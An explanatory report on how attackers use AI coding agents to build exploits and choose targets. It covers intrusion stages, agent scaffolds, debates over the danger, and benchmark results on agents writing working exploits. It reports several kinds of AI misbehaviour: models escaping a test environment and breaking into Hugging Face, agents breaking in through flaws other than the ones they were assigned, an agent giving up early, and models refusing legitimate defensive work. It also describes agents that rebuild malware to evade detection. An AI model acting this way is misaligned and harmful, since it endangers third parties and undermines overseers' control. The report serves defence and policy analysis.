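# How AI Agents Are Misused to Build Attack Tools and Choose Targets

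## What an attacker needs and what an AI agent can supply

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, acting and reading the result until it reaches a goal. Companies sell agents for programming and office work. An agent with a command line and access to files is called a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. Attackers have used these products to write software for carrying out attacks and to help decide which victims and stolen files are worth their time. How much this adds to the danger depends on what attackers needed for a break-in before agents existed, and which of those needs an agent can meet.

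### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into somebody else's computer systems. It usually begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out what systems possible victims run, which of those systems can be reached from the internet, and who works there. Attackers get some of this information from public pages and the rest by scanning, in which a program tries large numbers of internet addresses and records which ones respond. Scanning takes little skill, but somebody has to interpret the results.

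The attacker then needs a way in, such as a stolen password, an employee who believes a false story, or an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the most common way in, used in 32% of the break-ins that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Deception by telephone was second, at 11%.

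The effort needed to develop an exploit depends heavily on the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* studied more than 200 such flaws from 2002 to 2016. It found that once someone had discovered a flaw, developing a fully functioning exploit took a median of 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

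An n-day is a flaw that is public and usually patched but still present on many machines. It is much cheaper than a zero-day because anyone who takes the patch apart can find the flaw. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA), found that in most cases an exploit was widely available on criminal forums less than a week after the patch came out. Owners were slower to install patches. Months after Microsoft patched its Exchange mail server in February 2023, about a tenth of the servers still lacked the fix. Criminals therefore had little reason to pay for zero-days, though a few groups used them. In Kutscher's figures for 2025, the mean time to exploitation had fallen to an estimated seven days *before* the patch. A minority of flaws exploited long in advance can pull a mean below zero,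 so the estimate is compatible with most criminals still waiting for the patch.

Breaking in gives the attacker one machine or account, which is seldom the one they need. They still have to work out what kind of network they are in, gain wider permissions, and move to other machines on it (lateral movement). This used to require a trained person to type a command, read the output, work out what it implied, and type another. No two networks have quite the same layout, so a fixed script can do only part of the work. NCSC and NCA note that many criminals are not experts in conducting attacks.

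What attackers do once inside depends on their motive. Extortionists copy data out, often encrypt the victim's files with ransomware as well, and demand payment. Spies want to keep their access. Across all the 2025 investigations that Kutscher summarises, the median time between entry and detection was 14 days, but for espionage it was 122 days. Both kinds of attacker also need someone to go through the stolen data, because a few hundred thousand documents are worth nothing until the attacker knows what is in them.

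Few ransomware criminals do all of this themselves. Brokers collect stolen logins in bulk, test them, estimate what the organisation behind each one is worth, and resell the best for thousands of dollars. "Affiliates" buy that access and do the hands-on work inside the network, using ransomware rented from a third group. In this business, at least, code seems to have been less scarce than people who could use it. One seller offered the complete source code for working ransomware for 2,000 dollars. The groups that rent out ransomware used to keep roughly 45% of the ransom, and the NCSC and NCA observed that competition had pushed the figure lower, with the larger share going to the affiliate, who does more of the work.

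The trade has sped up since. The median time between a break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection. This division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

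Most criminals take whatever access they can get, then filter it for organisations likely to pay. Ranking possible victims, systems or stolen data by their value to the attacker is called target triage, and criminals do much of it after they have gained access. Spies more often start from a named ministry or company and triage what they find inside.

### A catalogue of techniques

Investigators describe these stages in a shared vocabulary, MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains it, calls it a "knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques, grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is something the attacker is trying to achieve, such as Initial Access, Lateral Movement or Exfiltration (copying data out), and a technique is one way of achieving it. The part that covers company networks begins with Reconnaissance and ends with Impact, when an attacker destroys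 data or makes systems unavailable. But attacks may skip tactics or take them in another order, according to F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK?*.

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the current release, version 20. Older analyses list 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, which split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

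The ATT&CK catalogue records what an attacker did better than it records whether a person or a program chose to do it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a June analysis by Anthropic staff, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) complained that ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack or selects targets without a person. The October release added techniques that involve AI, but a count of techniques will still look much the same whether a human or a program made the decisions between one technique and the next. Much of the dispute about AI agents concerns those decisions.

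### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot returns text, so someone who asks it for a program gets a draft that they must still save and run. When it crashes, they have to work out which line of the error message matters, paste that back and ask again. The first crash may well end the project for someone who cannot program.

An agent automates the steps that follow the draft. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent does this. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The cycle stops when the model returns a final message. Bolin notes that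 the main product is often the code the agent has written or changed on the user's machine, rather than the final message.

Anthropic's guide for developers describes a small repair made through this loop. A user asks the agent to fix a program's failing tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether other code behaves as it should. On its first turn, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it opens the program and the test file. On the third, it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports that the bug is fixed. The user never explained what the mistake was. If a test had still failed, the new error would have been added to the prompt and the agent could have tried again.

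The example involves nothing clever, but it matters because an agent can easily try again. In *Designing agentic loops*, the programmer Willison (2025) calls coding agents "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems", and thinks they do best where success is easy to recognise but reaching it takes tedious trial and error. Much attack tooling fits that description fairly well, since an exploit either opens the test machine or it does not. An attacker who has a copy of the target software can let an agent keep failing in private until the money runs out. Any tool that results has run at least once, whereas code drafted by a chatbot may never have been run.

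Passing a test shows only that code works under the conditions tested. The repaired program in Anthropic's example passes three tests but might still fail a fourth that nobody wrote. For the same reason, a tool that works on the attacker's own machine can fail in a real network, where each failure may alert a defender.

The scaffold is the software around the model, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the "harness". It supplies the tools, the memory, the standing instructions and, in larger set-ups, sub-agents, which are copies of the model that each do part of the job and return a summary. Scaffolds matter for long tasks because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session fills that space, the scaffold condenses the earlier part, and detailed instructions from the beginning may be lost. An attack that lasts days and touches dozens of machines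 reaches this limit quickly unless someone has built a scaffold that keeps records outside that space.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code, a coding agent, can also do anything its user could do from the command line. Its permission settings range from asking the user before each file edit and command to having a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, screen most actions and block the risky ones. Asking the user for approval guards the user against the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect a third party when the user is the attacker and approves every step.

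### Making tools, operating them, judging what is valuable

An agent could contribute to an intrusion in three ways. It could *make* tools before the attack begins, by writing the exploit, the malware or the script that copies data out. It could *operate* them by running commands against a live system, reading the output and choosing the next command, as the affiliate does. It could also *judge*, by ranking victims or picking out the stolen files that are worth money or of interest to a spy, as the broker does with a batch of stolen logins.

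Guru and colleagues similarly distinguish building tools in advance from hands-on work inside a network. They treat orchestration, where an agent chains many stages together with little human help, as a further category. In this report's terms, orchestration is sustained operation combined with some judgement.

Evidence that an agent made one of these contributions is poor evidence that it made another, though people who argue about the danger often conflate them. A script recovered from an attacker's server shows that a person or an agent made a tool, but not that the tool ever ran against a victim. A log of an agent's commands inside a network shows that the agent operated there, but a person may have told it which victim to attack. "Judgement" can mean anything from sorting files by a rule the user wrote, which is clerical work, to choosing the next victim unprompted, which is a decision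 the agent has taken over.

There is also a technical reason to expect the three to develop unevenly. Trial and error works best when failures are clear. A broken script produces an error message, and a rejected command usually does too. But if an agent ranks the wrong database first, the mistake may only come to light weeks later, when the victim declines to pay, or it may never come to light. Trial and error therefore helps less with judgement than with building tools, and for judgement the agent has to rely on what the model already knows about companies, documents and money. Models know quite a lot about these, so they may still judge well, but success at building tools isn't enough to show that they do.

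### Capability, uplift and dual use

Capability is what a model can do. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than without it. Calculating uplift requires estimating what the attacker would have achieved without the system, which is not observed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

An agent's capability can be a poor guide to how much it helps an attacker. Suppose an agent can write a working exploit for a well-known n-day. A criminal who would otherwise have found the same exploit on a forum that week gains a few days at most, but someone with no contacts or training might carry out an attack that would otherwise never have happened. Similarly, an agent of ordinary ability that reads stolen mail all night may add more to a spy's output than a much more capable one that writes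 code the spy already had.

Where an agent helps therefore matters as much as how good it is. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes identifying an attack's bottlenecks, the stages that pose significant hurdles for the attacker, and measuring those hurdles in time, effort, knowledge and the difficulty of working at scale. If ransomware code costs 2,000 dollars, an agent that writes it saves its user about that much. An agent that could do the affiliate's work inside the network would supply something much scarcer than code.

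Almost all the knowledge and tools an attacker needs also have legitimate uses, including in defence, a problem known as dual use. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, and RAND lists these testers among the users of zero-day exploits, along with academics, criminals, militaries and governments. The programs that affiliates favour once they are inside a network were mostly made for system administrators or for teams who stage practice attacks, which is why, as NCSC and NCA concede, nobody can simply ban them.

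This difficulty is greater with AI agents. A provider can try to limit misuse through safeguards such as refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen requests, account bans and identity checks. But a request to find out whether a certain server still has a certain flaw may be worded identically whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker. The attacker lacks the owner's permission but can claim to have it without giving any proof.

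## Three views of how serious the danger is

Nearly everyone who follows cyberattacks professionally accepts that criminals and spies now use AI agents, but they disagree about how much this matters. Threat analysts at Anthropic and Google think agents have largely ended the shortage of skill and labour that used to hold attackers back. Sceptics, several of them veterans of security firms and government agencies, think agents have merely made old attacks cheaper, and complain that the companies raising the alarm publish too little for anyone to check their claims. Many network defenders worry more about losing access to the same models. Some people hold more than one of these views without contradiction, since a model might help attackers a great deal and defenders even more.

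### Skill and labour no longer limit attackers

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report on misuse that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its analysts reason that attackers used to be short of working exploits and people skilled enough to use them, and that agents now supply both. They point to operations they shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. An activist hacker using stolen access keys, several criminals after money and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. The analysts judge that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

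Anthropic's analysts think that states and small criminal groups now differ mainly in what they want, so they no longer treat a well-made tool or a patient operation as a sign that a government was behind it. If the analysts are right, investigators have lost a clue to who is responsible for an attack.

The economic part of the argument is the most persuasive, because it doesn't require agents to be brilliant. An agent lowers the cost of an attack while the likely takings stay about the same. Suppose a skilled affiliate needs two weeks to break into a small company that would pay 5,000 dollars at most. Few affiliates would bother. If an agent can do most of the work overnight, that company and thousands like it become worth attacking.

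When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers have to alter it, which used to take a programmer's time. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and rebuilt any that were detected. The analysts conclude that, "at least in theory", capable attackers could get past new detections faster than defenders can write them.

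Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. The attackers in these cases used weaker models, so the cases may understate what attackers will manage once stronger ones are easy to get. But the company chose its most notable and novel cases for publication. They are good evidence of what some attackers can do, but not of how many do it.

Google's analysts moved towards the same position during 2026. In April, Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said AI was giving attackers scale, speed and sophistication, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Some attackers now ask a model for help when they would once have paused an operation, sometimes for days or weeks, to research the next step or find somebody who could help. Joyce acknowledged that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were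 not yet common, but expected them "very, very soon".

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described models as "expert-level force multipliers" for finding flaws and writing exploits. It also reported the first case of attackers having a zero-day exploit that the group believed AI had helped to develop. But it also found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

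By September the group was describing "highly autonomous systems capable of reasoning through complex tasks", in a passage that Gizmodo quotes. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, went further in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, adding that their operations had benefited. His example was a group of criminals who planned, built and carried out a mass theft of logins in under six hours. He expects others to prefer attacks "faster than we can respond to". His claim about all threat actors is fairly weak, since he qualified it with "in some capacity", which would include a criminal who only uses a chatbot to correct spelling. His point about speed is harder to dismiss, because a defender who needs a day to react to an alarm would be too late to stop a six-hour attack, whether a person or a program carried it out.

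Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, declared that the era of agentic attackers had "effectively arrived". Its main evidence was an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, while being tested with relaxed safeguards, escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. No criminal directed them, but Talos thinks it is only a matter of time before criminals direct such attacks. Talos also found that attackers who use AI vary widely in sophistication, depending on how much they know. This fits poorly with Anthropic's heading, because if results still depend on the attacker's knowledge, skill is still a limit, though perhaps a looser one.

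### Familiar attacks, made cheaper

Selena Larson, principal threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin in November 2026 that the promise of "better, faster, stronger" attackers was "marketing nonsense". Coker (2026) reports in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* that Proofpoint often finds malware that doesn't work, or whose comments don't match what the program does. One criminal group, known for convincing impersonations of US government agencies, got worse after it started using AI. Its emails often no longer matched their subject lines and attachments, and some had no text at all. Larson even considers flawless prose a handicap, because real people misspell things. She sees AI as a productivity tool that is "only as good as its operator", so a careless operator who uses it produces more careless work.

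Her evidence probably understates how much AI helps attackers, while Anthropic's probably overstates it. Proofpoint studies attacks from the receiving end, where it can detect AI involvement mainly when something reveals it, often a mistake. Well-written malware looks much the same whether an agent or a person wrote it. Anthropic can see the attackers' sessions, including the competent ones, but publishes the most striking. Neither sample is a sound basis for estimating how much AI helps the average attacker.

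Hardly anyone disputes that the techniques are old. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face. Anthropic agrees. The attacks in its September report relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and none depended on a technique new to defenders. Some of the attackers found new flaws, but they used them in recognisable ways.

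Anthropic also accepts that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, and were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents brought back. In several of the most serious break-ins it describes, a person directed every step, so an operation's autonomy is a poor guide to the harm it does.

Larson's conclusion that "defense is going to remain the same" only partly follows. Defenders facing a familiar attack know what to do about it, such as installing the patch or requiring a second proof of identity at login, but they don't know how many attacks to expect or how long they will have to respond. If affiliates' work was the scarce input in ransomware, as the division of ransoms suggests, then making that work plentiful could produce a good deal more crime without anyone inventing anything. Larson accepts that AI has made attacks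 faster and easier to scale.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects further objections from security professionals, mostly to warnings about agents that escape their makers' control rather than about criminals who misuse them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, persist or escape the police. Predictions about criminals who misuse agents can be judged equally well by whether they explain these steps.

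Mixing up the two fears makes both harder to assess. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) accuses influential commentators of conflation and deliberate vagueness. His example is an article that listed a rise in AI agents accessing bank accounts alongside reports of cyberattacks, even though such an agent may be working for the account's owner.

### Can outsiders check the evidence?

The complaint about secrecy peaked in November 2025 over Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. It called the operation "highly sophisticated" and a "fundamental shift". The claim that drew the most attention was that AI had performed 80 to 90% of the campaign, a figure repeated in the headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic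 reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, found no indicators of compromise in the report. These are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check their own networks. He also objected that the techniques were off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A specialist in offensive security who writes as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, listed what such a report normally contains, including the tools used, the dates and advice for defenders, and complained that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable".

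Jen Easterly, a former director of America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was kinder to Anthropic, crediting it for disclosing the attacks. She also asked the better question, which was how much AI had contributed. She said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really sped up and which ordinary tools could have done, how often the model had hallucinated, or how often people had to step in.

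The headline figure is also unclear, because it could be a percentage of commands, hours or decisions. An agent issues commands much faster than a person can, so it might account for nine-tenths of the commands in an operation where a person made every important decision. The description "highly sophisticated" is doubtful as well. The group connected Claude to freely available security tools and split the work into small tasks. This took competence, but any team building a serious product on a coding agent has to do the same. That is worrying in its own way, because competent engineers are much more common than brilliant hackers.

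Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. He also narrowed the claim, saying that people had built the scaffold, which was the hardest part. A person also chose the target and checked what Claude had found before it went on to test for weaknesses. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. His account is easier to defend than the headline, but outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate.

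Some critics suspected hidden motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta was releasing free models itself at the time. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose an American product whose maker watches for misuse, and guessed that they wanted people to notice. These suspicions are a good reason to ask for the logs, but they aren't evidence of what the logs contain.

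Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases, and in July Microsoft had already published an account of one of the methods the report describes. Some of the evidence also comes from companies that don't sell AI models. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity judged that a group with suspected links to China was using language models. It published indicators with that judgement, but warned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro, examined more than 200 session logs from one criminal's use of Gemini CLI and estimated that he did 11% of the work himself.

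However, indicators prove less than the critics implied. A server address can help a company find out whether an attacker has been in its network, but not whether a person or an agent decided to go there. Session logs can show that, but usually only the AI company has them, unless investigators recover a copy elsewhere. Even a complete log can't show uplift, so Easterly's question would remain partly unanswered.

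### Defenders gain as much or more

Security practitioners made their most organised case against restriction in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for attacks. Within days the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It was addressed to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, according to SC Media. Axios reported just over 40 signatories in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) and nearly 150 a day later in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

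The trouble reportedly began when Amazon found a way to make Fable write "proofs of concept", programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use these to understand flaws and decide which to fix first. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and described the prompts as defensive. She saw no fix that would leave the model as useful to defenders as before. Such a fix seems unlikely, because the program that proves a flaw to a system's owner may be most of what an attacker needs. Stamos feared a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", while foreign attackers carried on with whatever tools they had.

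Defenders stand to lose a way of finding flaws in their own software. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to find 271 flaws that it then fixed in a single Firefox release, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, wants banks and other critical infrastructure to scan their own systems with the best available AI. He would include infrastructure in allied countries, because the failure of a major European bank would hurt the United States too. Swire compares the order to the American export controls on encryption of the early 1990s, many of which the Clinton administration later loosened. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey expects people to find ways around an outright ban, and worries that customers abroad will turn to Chinese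 models.

Defenders also lose time when a model refuses legitimate work, even with no government involved. In a separate article, Cisco Talos calls this the "safety penalty" and argues that attackers avoid it by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face ran into this problem during the July break-in, when the first model it tried would not help investigate. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 2,390 real examples from an American student competition in cyber defence. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. Since the defenders' purpose was the same, the difference must come largely from how the models reacted to vocabulary.

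This is good evidence that restrictions hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix is installed. A browser that updates itself can quickly deliver hundreds of fixes to most of its users, but the owners of mail servers can leave a patch uninstalled for months, during which attackers can study it to learn about the flaw. AI therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers where updates are automatic, and helps attackers more where they are not.

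It is also unclear whether defenders need the strongest models. The security company Aisle combines proprietary models with open ones that it has trained on its own expertise. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, told Axios that this approach finds bugs in well-defended code at a fraction of the cost of brute force with a frontier model (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, 2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored Fable after about two weeks. If Fort is right, the interruption may have hurt defenders less than the signatories feared. But this also weakens the case for the ban, because attackers can combine cheaper models too.

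In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies backed a second open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they predicted that attacks using AI would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. They also said there was a "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and asked for more defenders to have AI with strong security skills. Several of these companies sell such AI, but someone who expects capable models to spread whatever any one government does still has good reason to want defenders to get them early.

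### Where the views meet and where they part

Everyone here expects faster attacks by mostly familiar methods, and people on all sides recommend much the same precautions. The August letter blames unpatched software, weak authentication and excessive permissions, a list that would have looked unremarkable ten years ago. Its backers insist that "status quo security won't be enough" and Larson that defence will stay the same, yet both could be right if the old precautions now have to happen in days instead of months. The remaining disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

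1. Do the tools work? Proofpoint's broken malware and Google's zero-day exploit cannot both be typical of what attackers get from AI. It also matters whether a tool works against a victim or only on the attacker's own test machine.

2. Who picks the targets? Anthropic's analysts think that people still mostly do, while Google's describe systems that make decisions without human oversight. If someone has to choose each victim and review each haul, that person's working day puts a ceiling on the number of attacks. An agent that does the choosing removes it.

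3. How large is the uplift? Klein's team of ten is an estimate for one well-organised group, and Talos found that results varied with what the attacker already knew. The danger looks very different if AI mainly makes experts faster than if it turns people who could not previously attack anyone into competent intruders, because there are far more of the latter.

4. Do safeguards hold? The case for restricting models assumes that refusals, bans and identity checks stop a fair number of attackers. If most of them can switch to a stolen account or an open model, the restrictions fall mainly on defenders who obey the rules. If most cannot, some lost time for defenders may be a price worth paying.

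## Laboratory tests of whether agents write working attack code

Researchers who test an agent in a laboratory know what it started with, can read everything it did and can run the finished attack themselves, so their tests are the best evidence of whether the tools work. But the researchers also choose the target, the starting point and the definition of success, and changing any of these can affect the score as much as changing the model does.

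### The GPT-4 experiments of 2024

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois ran the experiments that first drew wide attention to this question. In 2024 they set an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to attack 15 flaws that were already public, known as n-days. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the published descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Because the agent could use a description of a flaw but rarely find the flaw itself, the danger seemed to lie with n-days. The group later tested teams in which a planning agent passes work to specialised agents, and these exploited 42% of a harder set.

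People still quote these figures, although the tests covered only a handful of tasks and used a model that is now several generations old. Agents no longer need to be given a description of the flaw. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox. Researchers now also test agents on software that is much harder to attack.

### ExploitGym: from a crash to a working exploit

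Many flaws are discovered when malformed input crashes a program. A crash alone is mostly a nuisance, and to turn it into an exploit, an attacker has to work out what went wrong in the program's memory, gain some control over that memory, and extend that control until the program runs commands it shouldn't. Specialists have found this difficult for decades, and a solution for one program seldom works on another.

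*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents can write working attack code. Its 898 tasks were based on real flaws, 520 of them in ordinary programs from 161 projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 were in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

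For each task, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggered it and a running copy of the software to attack, but not the patch. The target held a secret value that the agent could read only by running code without permission, so submitting the right value proved that the agent had broken in. Because it might have used a different flaw, a second AI agent read the record of each apparent success and judged whether the exploit used the assigned one. The researchers tested two versions of this judge on 58 attempts that people had already labelled. One version agreed with the human labels on all 58 attempts, and the other agreed on 56.

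Each attempt was limited to two hours. The researchers worked under the providers' schemes for approved security research, which switch off the filters that normally screen requests. In the main run, they also switched off standard protections in the target software. These protections put data at unpredictable addresses, detect some kinds of memory damage, or confine a component that an attacker has taken over. The researchers then turned the protections on and had each agent repeat the tasks it had solved.

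| Model | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | All tasks (of 898) | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
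| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Mythos Preview, the best of the seven models, exploited about one flaw in six with the protections off and one in twenty with them on. Because the protections are widely used, the lower rate is the better guide to what an attacker using that model could have expected. Even at that rate, an attacker with a long list of flaws to try could succeed with some of them. Four of the seven models exploited no flaws with the protections on, so in the spring of 2026 only a few models, from two companies, could exploit properly defended software.

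Successful attempts took Mythos Preview 55 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 about 50, whereas RAND found that people who had discovered a zero-day took a median of 22 days to write an exploit for it. The comparison favors the agents, because the two-hour limit excluded any slower successes and most of the agents' exploits failed against the standard protections, but the gap is still very large. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 each, or roughly $260 per success, counting the failures.

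Some failures had little to do with skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and the records of its attempts showed that it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even with the filters off. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after its first half-hour, but when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it was still solving new ones near the end. Together, the agents exploited 239 different flaws, counting these longer runs.

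Agents also broke into many targets through a flaw other than the one they were assigned. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but 69 and 90 of these break-ins, respectively, did not count towards the official score. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was hopeless and searched the program for another. An attacker would not care which flaw the agent used, and the two models were almost level when all break-ins are counted.

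The ranking of the top two models is also uncertain for other reasons. Mythos Preview had extra instructions that the other models did not get. Wang and colleagues obtained its results in collaboration with Anthropic and used only the less accurate of the two judges. The academic authors designed the benchmark, but colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments. These problems do not affect the much larger gap between the top two models and the rest.

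The tasks leave out Windows, iOS and Android. V8 ran as a standalone program, without the other defenses of a full browser. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited, so the highest possible score may be well below 100%.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has far exceeded these scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached 42.4% on ExploitGym, though the test conditions may have differed. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of the same skill, but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how well the model exploits new flaws. Its training data may have included public discussion of the older flaws, or the newer flaws may have been harder.

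With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 solved none of the ExploitGym tasks, so a paying customer would not have got the reported scores with plain requests. The filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and in the rest the agent never got past exploring. The researchers did not try to disguise their requests in that run, whereas an attacker would.

### Exploits priced in simulated dollars

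An exploit for an obscure program and one that empties a bank count equally toward a success rate. In a late 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues avoided this problem by testing agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency without anybody's approval. Their code and the amount of money they hold are often public, so researchers can measure an exploit by how much money it could steal.

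The researchers collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They tested the agent on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time of each attack, so no real money moved. The agent received some starting money and had an hour to find a flaw in the contract and write a program that exploited it. The researchers then ran the program and counted the attempt as a success if the agent gained at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency.

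Together, ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the real attacks on these contracts had been public for years, so the models could have encountered them in their training data. The researchers therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, a little over half, for up to $4.6 million in simulated funds.

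The researchers emphasize that the amount agents stole doubled about every 1.3 months over the year, but this trend deserves less weight than the success rate. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million stolen, so the trend depends heavily on when a model first exploited those two and how much it took from them. On one of them, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it went on to attack everything else that shared the flaw. The share of contracts that agents successfully stole from rose strikingly, from 2% to 56% in a year.

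They also conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain thefts of 2025. This overstates what the agents could do, because the benchmark excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. Every contract in it had also already been robbed, so there was always a flaw for the agents to find, although they did not know what it was.

Xiao and colleagues removed that advantage by running Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, and the exploits were worth $3,694 in all. Running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476, so an attacker would have made a profit of $218, or $109 per exploit. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real thief discovered it independently and took about $1,000. A volunteer rescued the money put at risk by the other flaw.

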